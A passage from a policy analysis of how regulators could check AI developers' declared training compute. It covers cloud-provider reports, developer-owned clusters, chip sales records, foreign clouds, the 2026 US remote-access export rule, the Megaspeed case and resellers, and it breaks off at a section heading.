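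Employers also have a reason to report wages in full, because they can usually deduct reported wages from their taxable profits. An employer that helps a worker hide wages may therefore pay more tax itself. A cloud provider gets no such benefit from reporting all of a customer's compute, and a provider that owns part of the customer may gain by reporting less.

The tax figures are averages over millions of people, but there are few large AI developers. A tax authority can tolerate some cheating as long as most of the money comes in, while an AI regulator may care about a single concealed model. But an AI regulator with a hundred declarations a year could examine each by hand and question the engineers who managed the run, whereas the IRS has to match most returns by computer.

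The biggest difference between cloud reports and third-party tax reports is probably coverage. Third parties reported 95 percent of income in Denmark, and most of the tax evasion was in the other 5 percent. Cloud reports would leave out a larger share of training, because a developer that owns its chips, like a self-employed plumber, has no outside party to report what it did.

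## Clusters that developers own

A cloud report depends on one company renting machines from another. In AGORA's copy of the 2024 proposed rule, a customer is anyone "who contracts with an IaaS provider". The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule covers services in which the customer doesn't control the hardware but contracts with a third party for access to it. A developer that trains on its own machines isn't anyone's customer, so no provider has to report the run, however large. Lowering the threshold or covering American customers would not change this.

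### Clouds that train their own models

Google rents chips to Anthropic and other customers, and also supplies its own AI lab, Google DeepMind. When a division of Google uses Google's machines, no value passes between two parties, so there is no "transaction" to report. But part of the lab is a British company, which the rule would treat as a foreign person. If that company paid Google for computing, the payment could, on a literal reading, be a covered transaction that Google would have to report.

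Such a report would be better than nothing, since a false one would carry the usual penalties. But the same corporate group would produce both the declaration and the cloud report, so its managers could make the two figures agree before sending either. Google's auditors check what outside customers pay it, but they have much less reason to check how it divides chips among its own teams.

A small error in that division could hide a large run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google was operating AI chips equivalent to 3.4 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, one percent of them could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 85 days. An outsider would have to account for more than 99 percent of Google's chips to rule out a hidden run of that size.

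### Who runs the machines

Legal ownership doesn't reliably show whether anyone outside the developer could report a run. According to Epoch AI, outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centers and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site, often through companies set up for the purpose. These investors don't operate the machines and have no records of what the chips do. A regulator should ask who operates the chips and sells access to them.

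| Arrangement | Contract with an outsider | Who holds the chips | Who has usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the site and the chips | None for computing | Developer or its parent | Developer or its parent |
| Developer leases a whole building | Lease with a landlord | Developer, or a firm that leases chips to it | Developer; the landlord may know the total power |
| Co-location | Agreement for space, power and cooling | Developer | Developer; the building's owner may meter its power |
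| Developer rents a dedicated site | Cloud contract | Cloud provider | Provider and developer |

Google, Meta and SpaceX are the main examples of developers that fully own their clusters. SpaceX acquired xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and with it the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

Anthropic may become the main example of a developer that leases its buildings. By June 2026, it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers totaling over one gigawatt, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. It planned to operate the sites itself. The next month, it agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of GPU capacity from the chip maker AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

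Anthropic could also fill such buildings with leased chips. The leasing firm would probably not be an IaaS provider, because the rule describes a service whose customer typically doesn't manage most of the hardware, and here Anthropic would manage all of it. Even if the firm had to report, it would know the number of chips and the length of the lease, but not how Anthropic used the chips.

The 2024 proposed rule contains an example of co-location, in which a company places its servers in someone else's building. An American company agrees to train a large model for a foreign one, using servers in a third company's building. The American company must report the run. The building's owner is not required to, which makes sense because it supplies space, power and cooling and has no way of knowing what the servers are doing. But Commerce would then receive a report only from the company that trains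 the model, and would have nothing to compare it with.

If the American company trained the model for itself, there would be no foreign customer and so no report. A foreign developer could also avoid a report by putting its own servers in an American building, because it would be renting floor space rather than computing power.

A data center that a cloud provider dedicates to one developer can look much like one the developer owns. Amazon built the Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and by the end of 2025 the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the largest. But Amazon owns the chips and rents them out, so it has the records needed for a cloud report. Since the whole campus serves one customer, a regulator could also compare that report with the site's electricity use.

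Colossus 1 shows that whether an outside company has records of a developer's work depends on who owns the cluster and who uses it. Until May 2026, SpaceX's own lab used Colossus 1, and no outside company had records of the work. SpaceX then agreed to rent all of it, along with part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX now bills a competitor for the same chips and could report on that competitor's training runs.

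### How much frontier compute escapes

Ownership figures alone exaggerate the gap. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it to others. This concentration would help a regulator, which could collect most cloud reports from a few companies.

A better measure is the share of leading developers' compute that comes from their own company's machines. In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates the compute available to five American labs for research, training and serving users. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents by comparing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations with an H100's. The table gives its central estimates.

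| Lab | End of 2024 (thousand H100 equivalents) | End of 2025 (thousand H100 equivalents) | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 | Rented |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 | Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 635 | Mostly SpaceX's |

Cloud reports would have missed an estimated 57 percent of the five labs' compute at the end of 2024 (about 835,000 H100 equivalents) and 49 percent a year later (about 3.03 million). This estimate counts DeepMind's compute, the part of Meta's lab that runs on Meta's chips, and the part of SpaceXAI that runs on Colossus, and treats the rest as rented. It assumes a rule that covers every large customer. The 2024 proposal excluded American-owned accounts, so reports under it would probably have missed nearly all of the compute in the table.

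These shares are rough estimates. Combining Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges, assuming their errors are independent, gives about 45 to 70 percent for 2024 and 40 to 60 percent for 2025. The ranges overlap, so the share may not have fallen.

Most of the uncertainty comes from Google and Meta, which use their chips for many purposes besides frontier AI. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but it is unclear whether she was counting chips, power or money. That half also includes business customers' use of DeepMind's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates the share used by Meta's lab at between a third and four-fifths.

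Rented compute is easier for outsiders to estimate because it involves a payment. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100 equivalents from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, and at 1.64 million from its reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices. The two methods agree less well for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. For Anthropic, they conflict. Its reported 2025 spending was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo, which may be biased, put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. An investigator could look into a conflict like this, but could not make the same comparison for DeepMind, which has no cloud bill.

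The apparent shift towards renting fits how the labs have grown. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew almost fivefold in 2025, while the other three labs' compute on their own companies' machines grew about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry as a whole (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Even Google, probably the world's largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

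Anthropic's plans could reverse the trend. A gigawatt of chips as efficient as the Nvidia and Google chips of 2025 would provide nearly a million H100 equivalents, not much less than all the compute Anthropic had at the end of that year. If Anthropic had already been running that much itself, on top of what it rented, the share missing from cloud reports would have been about 56 percent. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes contracts for TPUs and GPUs worth $800 billion. The share of future compute missing from cloud reports will depend heavily on how many of those chips Anthropic operates itself.

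The estimate covers all the labs' compute, not just what they use for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That leaves about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research. Weak evidence from Alphabet's accounts suggests about a million for DeepMind, so the share for training may not be very different. The figures leave out the leading Chinese labs because Epoch AI has so far covered only the largest American developers.

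### A duty on cluster owners

Order 14110 separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In a notice of 11 September 2024, Commerce proposed making such reports routine (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second; the order had set the networking threshold at 100. It also covered any training run above 10^26 operations, regardless of who owned the machines.

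American companies would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security by email every quarter of any such cluster or run, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. After its last notification, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to add. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or over 300 hours each. Commerce had estimated that a cloud report would take 20 minutes.

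The bureau had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so the proposal would have made a one-time request regular. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction behind the proposal. But the duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which, unlike IEEPA, doesn't require a foreign party, so a new order could revive the duty for American owners.

The proposal would have covered the companies that cloud reports miss, but the information would have come from the developers. Each cluster's location would have been especially useful because an inspector can visit a building and count its racks, so a false report about a cluster is much riskier for a developer than one about a run that has left no visible trace.

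Knowing a cluster's size does little to show which runs took place on it. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than 11 days, and about 35 of them in a year. An owner that truthfully reported the cluster could declare one of those runs and leave out the rest.

The cluster threshold was also too high, for the same reason as in the interim test for cloud reports. The proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which prevents one common disagreement. But it didn't specify a number format, so a cluster of 70,000 H100s would be below the threshold at its 16-bit rate and above it at its 8-bit rate. A revived rule should set a much lower threshold and specify the number format.

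### Chip makers' sales records

Nvidia and AMD know how many chips they have sold, and neither gains much by helping a customer hide a cluster. Their records would be most useful for checking Meta and SpaceX, which buy most of their AI chips from the two chipmakers. A regulator could add up a company's purchases and ask where the chips are. A company that had bought 200,000 chips but reported clusters containing 150,000 would have to explain the difference.

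Published sales figures are too imprecise to check a developer's declaration of the chips it owns. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had Nvidia chips equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Vendors often book a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, before the final owner receives them, and installation can take months more. Epoch AI estimates that 55 to 88 percent of the chips Google owned were in operation.

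A regulator with access to invoices could do much better, especially if chip makers had to record each chip's serial number and final buyer. The regulator would still need the company to report when it installed, moved or scrapped chips.

Sales records are less independent when a cloud company designs its own chips. Amazon doesn't buy Trainium chips from an outside vendor the way Meta buys Nvidia's, and Epoch AI relies on Amazon's own disclosures for the number deployed. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, so its records could serve as a check. Observers could once tell who owned a chip from its type, but Epoch AI notes that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic.

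### Landlords, lenders and electricity suppliers

A landlord can confirm who leases a building, when the lease began, and how much power the building can supply. This would help a regulator find a cluster that a developer had left out of its report. It wouldn't help with the largest owned sites, such as Colossus, where the developer's parent has no landlord.

Lenders may know more about the hardware. Companies sometimes borrow against their chips, and a careful lender will want proof that the chips exist and of where they are. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of potential conflicts of interest from the loan. Broadcom would be both Anthropic's supplier and its lender, so it would have detailed records but also a strong interest in Anthropic's success. Lenders also don't need to know which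 models a borrower trains, as long as the borrower repays the loan.

An electricity supplier can confirm that a site is operating and roughly how large it is. A regulator has to know which chips the site uses to convert power into compute. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 750 H100s, or a mix of the Nvidia and Google chips in use in 2025 equivalent to about 980. The regulator also has to subtract cooling and other overheads, since a site can draw between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much power as its computers. A supplier's meter would not record power generated on site, such as the power SpaceX has generated with gas turbines in Memphis.

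An ordinary bill also can't show whether the chips were training a model or serving users, because both can keep a site busy around the clock. The building-level detector that Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed would need far more frequent readings than a supplier takes for billing. Even then, it would detect training but wouldn't identify the model or the developer's total for a run.

Combining such evidence works best when one company uses a known site for a single purpose. For Colossus, Epoch AI could use SpaceX's stock-market filings, which put the two sites at about one gigawatt, and satellite images of the second site as it grew. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 587,000 to 787,000 H100 equivalents. For DeepMind, which shares Google's chips with many other users, the range is 1 to 2.5 million.

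To find out which runs took place, a regulator would need the owner's job records, which show which chips each job used and for how long. The regulator could require owners of large clusters to keep these records and file the same report as a cloud provider. Inspectors could then visit a few sites at random each year and compare the records with readings from a power meter that the owner doesn't control. The prospect of an inspection might make owners' reports more accurate, as the threat of an audit did for self-reported income in Denmark.

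## Clouds outside US jurisdiction

A developer that rents chips can still avoid a cloud report if its provider has no duty to file one. The 2024 proposed rule would have imposed this duty only on US persons that offer IaaS, including their foreign branches. An American company that rents out machines in Frankfurt through a branch office would therefore have had to report a French customer's training run there.

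### Foreign subsidiaries of American clouds

American cloud companies often sell through subsidiaries abroad. Amazon's European cloud customers usually sign with a company in Luxembourg, and Google's with one in Ireland. Unlike a branch, which is part of its parent company, a subsidiary is a separate company organized under foreign law, so the Irish subsidiary is neither a US person nor a US provider under the rule's definitions.

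The customers of an American company's Irish subsidiary might still appear in a cloud report, depending on who owns the machines. The proposal treats an IaaS product as American if a US person owns it or if it operates inside the United States. If the American parent owns the servers and the Irish company only sells access to them, the Irish company looks like a foreign reseller. The parent would then have to make sure the subsidiary identifies its customers, and forward the subsidiary's reports on training runs. If the Irish company owns the servers, no US person is offering IaaS, and the rule probably doesn't apply. Commerce could argue that the parent owns the product indirectly, but the definition doesn't mention indirect ownership.

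An American provider could therefore take its European business outside the rule by transferring the servers to its subsidiaries. A final rule could prevent this by covering any foreign company that a US person owns or controls, as US sanctions on Iran already do.

### Providers with no American parent

The proposal didn't cover the Chinese data centers of Alibaba and Huawei, or independent operators such as Megaspeed in Singapore, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Humain in Saudi Arabia and Nebius in the Netherlands. It would probably have applied to such companies only where they operated in the United States.

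Epoch AI estimates that owners other than the five big American ones held 29 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This share includes American companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, so independent foreign clouds must own considerably less. An older Epoch AI dataset, from spring 2025, placed about 75 percent of the computing power of large AI clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China, but it covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

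Even a small share is enough for large training runs. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 40 percent utilisation and ordinary 16-bit precision, 35,000 of these chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for an office outside China. The requirement covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it still applied. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't buy chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence,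 but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

It could do so because the US government didn't regard cloud access as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it. This position is poorly suited to AI training, because the customer leaves with a trained model, which may be worth far more than the chip time used to produce it.

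Chinese companies have rented computing power outside US jurisdiction. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips. If each server held eight chips like the H100, the servers could have performed 10^25 operations in about four months. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks became stricter, it registered a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A provider that looked only at the customer's registration papers would have seen a local business.

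In November 2025, the newspaper described a similar arrangement in Indonesia, where the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center used by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 50 days. Both rentals seem to have been lawful at the time.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed's business was much larger. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in the region, including in Malaysia. Its financial statements for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. *Alibaba-Megaspeed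 financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports a financing link with the Chinese technology group Alibaba through units in Singapore and Malaysia. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity.

Internal Megaspeed documents reviewed by Reuters record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, mentions $3.6 billion in deposits linked to an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order for GB300 hardware from a supplier linked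 to Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, the GB300 order alone would buy about 16,000 chips, which could together perform 10^25 operations in a week. However, a contract doesn't prove that the chips were delivered, and the total may include some hardware twice if Megaspeed both bought and resold it.

How Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips is less certain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that the New York Times traced how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which had also co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the allegations "groundless".

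The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. US officials suspect this, but nobody has proved it publicly. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says that Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. This is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but it doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

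Renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba, unlike smuggling them, was probably lawful before November 2026 if Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Megaspeed would have needed a licence for the chips from the start. The legality of the whole business could therefore depend on who owned and ran it, which identity checks are supposed to establish. Singapore's authorities say that Alice Huang downplayed her role.

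The affair also weakens the hope that sellers will investigate their largest customers thoroughly. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia gave Megaspeed a coveted approval within four days of the company's creation. Nvidia may have examined Megaspeed more closely before later sales, and it told reporters that its policy is to comply with the rules. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Personal ties can make a supplier even less willing to look for a foreign owner behind a profitable customer.

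### How the 2026 remote-access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), within days of the resignation. The rule controls the chips according to how their owner will use them, rather than reclassifying cloud access as an export.

Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center in any foreign country that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

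American law covers chips made abroad with American technology, so it can apply to a sale between two companies in Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that the law also removes a common exception for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. A Taiwanese server maker therefore can't exempt an Nvidia chip by building it into a server.

An operator can't avoid the rule by changing customers after delivery either. If a data center in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents many of them to a Chinese developer, the change of use itself requires a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

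Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on operators that are still expanding and need more American chips, but it is less effective against those that already have all the chips they want.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The bureau says they don't pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and, later the same day, to train a language model. Unless the operator monitors the type of work, it has to rely on the customer's word that the exemption applies.

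### Converting the threshold into chips and days

A volume of computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If the result differs between number formats, the highest one counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 760 H100s reach the threshold.

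The table gives the same conversion for two newer Nvidia chips and the time a cluster exactly at the threshold would need to perform 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The B300 is the processor in GB300 systems.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Days to 10^25 operations, 16-bit | Days to 10^25 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 385 | 193 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 386 | 193 |
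| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 579 | 289 |

The B300 takes longer because its high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. Its 16-bit rate is only slightly higher than the B200's, so 200 B300s train more slowly than 333 B200s.

The threshold is low enough to catch any ordinary rental for a frontier model. A developer would need about 3,250 H100s to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than four times the threshold. With a cluster just below the threshold, the same work would take over a year at 16-bit precision, and 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The threshold also roughly matches a reporting threshold of 3 × 10^24 operations, which a cluster of 760 H100s would pass in just under four months.

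But TPP measures how fast chips can work, so a limit on it doesn't cap the total computation a customer performs. A customer could rent 700 H100s for two years and pass 10^25 operations without exceeding the limit. To check declarations, a regulator would also need to count chip-hours.

An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether their sites count as linked, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A customer that rents from several unconnected operators might still avoid the limit.

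It is also unclear whether an operator has to add together the computing power it rents to different customers. The rule's summary refers to computing power for "companies", but its background section refers to "an entity", so a cautious operator would count the total. An operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies is above the threshold in total, though far below it for each company.

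### Identifying customers without reporting their runs

The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described risk-based checks as what data centers must offer in exchange for controlled technology. The new rule makes these checks much more important, because an operator that gets a customer's ownership wrong may lose its supply of chips.

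The ultimate-parent test is the most useful part of the 2026 rule for corroborating declarations, because an operator has to work out which company is at the top of the group to apply it. A regulator that later obtained the operator's file might therefore find the name it needs to match the account with a declaration. Under the 2024 proposal, operators would have asked about individual beneficial owners and might never have learned the name of a Delaware subsidiary's French parent.

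However, the operator only has to find out whether the parent is in one of the listed countries. If a customer clearly belongs to a French or Indian group, the operator can stop before it has identified every owner. The rule also gives the operator a reason not to learn too much about a profitable customer. The "knowledge" standard discourages willful ignorance, but as in the Malaysian case, a customer can present local directors and an offshore parent. Few operators have experience with the kind of investigation needed to find the real owner.

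The rule creates a duty to know the customer, but nothing in its summary or background requires a data center operator to tell the US government how many chip-hours a customer used, how many operations the customer performed or whether the customer trained a model. Commerce would learn something from licence applications, which must explain who will use the chips and for what. But an application covers only planned use, and an operator that turns away Chinese customers may not have to apply.

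Commerce could change this without a new law by attaching conditions to the licenses. It could require each licensed data center to report its large customers' ultimate parents, chip-hours and rental dates every quarter. That would be the most practical way to get cloud reports from outside the United States, because foreign operators need the licenses and American courts would have little reason to object. The reports would cover only licensed data centers, but these would include those serving Chinese developers on a large scale.

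Such reports could often be compared with a declaration, because the EU's duties depend on where a developer offers its model, not where the model was trained. If a Chinese developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations in Malaysia and offers it in Europe, it must notify the European Commission. The cloud operator in Malaysia has records that could confirm how much compute the developer used, but it currently has no duty to send them to anyone.

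The new rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese developer that rents chips in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered that rental, but it never became law. An operator in Kuala Lumpur may therefore have to investigate a Chinese customer's parent company, while an operator in Virginia doesn't.

### The five countries and the rule they replace

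The rule also requires a licence for all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. The bureau considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if someone reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

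These reports could help a regulator locate clusters. If they showed that an American cloud company had received 20,000 chips in Johor, the regulator would know of a site that should appear in the company's other filings. They would not show who rented the chips. The exemption may also be too generous, since a Chinese developer can rent from an American company's Malaysian data center as easily as from a locally owned one. The separate licence requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies still applies there, but Commerce would have to rely on the American company to recognize when it needs a licence.

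The five-country list is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the new rule formally rescinds. The earlier rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips without a licence, arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, and most other countries had quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and says a government could double it by giving the United States certain assurances.

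Data center operators could also have qualified for special authorizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ on the rule listed requirements on ownership, data security, supply chains and staff. An operator that wanted to grow would have had to let officials examine its ownership, even if it had no Chinese customers. This would have given Commerce a broader view of foreign clouds than the 2026 rule does, but with much more diplomatic friction. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the earlier rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

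### Arguments over the 2026 rule

The bureau's main argument is that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the chips they were renting. It also argues that a company with enough computing power could train models that help develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage, regardless of where the chips are. This is persuasive, because a government gains little by forbidding the sale of a thousand chips to a company that can rent a hundred thousand across the border.

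However, Commerce has made its position less consistent. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review in January. Chinese companies may therefore obtain licences for some chips at home, while operators abroad need a licence to rent them similar chips.

Industry's formal objections are still to come, and the public comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on the method for adding up linked data centers, and it calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Operators have a good argument on earlier deployments, because the bureau's published position for years was that cloud access isn't an export, and its May 2026 guidance told genuine data center operators that they didn't have to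 stop using their chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* described that guidance as a temporary reprieve, which gave operators some warning about the future but didn't make their past rentals unlawful.

Other complaints concern how the government made the rule. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put it into force before taking comments (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A comment period usually reveals problems like the unclear wording on how to count customers in time, though speed is understandable when advance notice would let Chinese companies sign contracts before the deadline.

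The 2018 act gives the rule a firmer basis than the 2024 proposal had because it is a permanent law, so the rule doesn't depend on a president renewing a national emergency every year. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Commerce could then regulate a rental without identifying an export or transfer of chips, which would largely settle the argument about data centers that already have their chips.

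A longer-term objection, which commenters raised in 2021, is that foreign customers will leave for other providers. Changing providers doesn't exempt a customer from the 2026 rule if the new provider also uses American chips. Chinese developers could still switch to Chinese chips, and any that did so in a data center in China would put their training beyond the reach of American rules. For now, their willingness to pay for Nvidia chips abroad suggests that they find the alternatives inferior or too scarce.

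### Comparable duties in other countries

Other governments have mostly tried to control where chips go, not who rents them. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. Taiwan was considering a criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*). Such measures make smuggling riskier, but they don't require a data center to identify who uses the chips that stay in the country.

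The EU imposes the strongest duty on developers to declare their compute, but its AI Act doesn't require cloud providers to report customers' training runs. The European Commission can ask a developer for documents, which may include its cloud invoices. Invoices supplied by the developer are weaker evidence than invoices obtained directly from the provider, because a dishonest developer could leave out an account.

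China comes closer to a general duty to identify customers. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to verify users' real identities for many services, and Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names. Chinese authorities could probably use these records, together with the providers' billing data, to check what Chinese developers tell them. US and EU regulators have no comparable access.

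## Resellers, and runs spread over several providers

A provider that has to report may not know who is using its machines, because its customer may be a reseller. The provider then has reliable records of how much its chips were used, but only the reseller knows who used them.

### One rental through a reseller

Suppose an American provider rents 20,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore for a year. The reseller rents 15,000 of them to a French developer for 120 days, and the rest to smaller customers. The table shows what each company would normally know.

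| Information | American provider | Singaporean reseller | French developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the developer is | Only if the reseller tells it | Yes | Yes |
| Who owns the developer | No | As far as its checks went | Yes |
| Total chip-hours the reseller rented | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip-hours the developer used | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw and network traffic | Often | Rarely | Partly |
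| Operations in the training run | A rough estimate, if it can isolate the run | A rough estimate | Yes |

If the developer had rented directly, the provider would have the developer's identity and usage under one account. But the developer rented through a reseller, so the provider's invoice is made out to a Singaporean company and covers 175 million chip-hours, of which the developer used 43 million. Neither the name nor the amount matches the developer's declaration. To connect the invoice to the declaration, a regulator would need the reseller's records of which machines each customer had and when.

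How much the provider can see depends on how the reseller works. Some resellers mainly handle payment and support, and each of their customers has a separate account on the provider's system. The provider can then count each customer's chip-hours, even if it knows the customer only by an account number. Other resellers rent whole machines and use their own software to divide them among customers, so the provider sees only one customer, the reseller.

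BSA told Commerce that providers "do not have visibility into a reseller's environment". That is true of the customers' names and software, but a provider can still see its own network. If the reseller reported that no customer had more than 1,000 chips, but 15,000 chips were exchanging data in the pattern of a training run, the provider would have good reason to doubt the report, though it still wouldn't know whose run it was.

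### What the 2024 proposal asked of resellers

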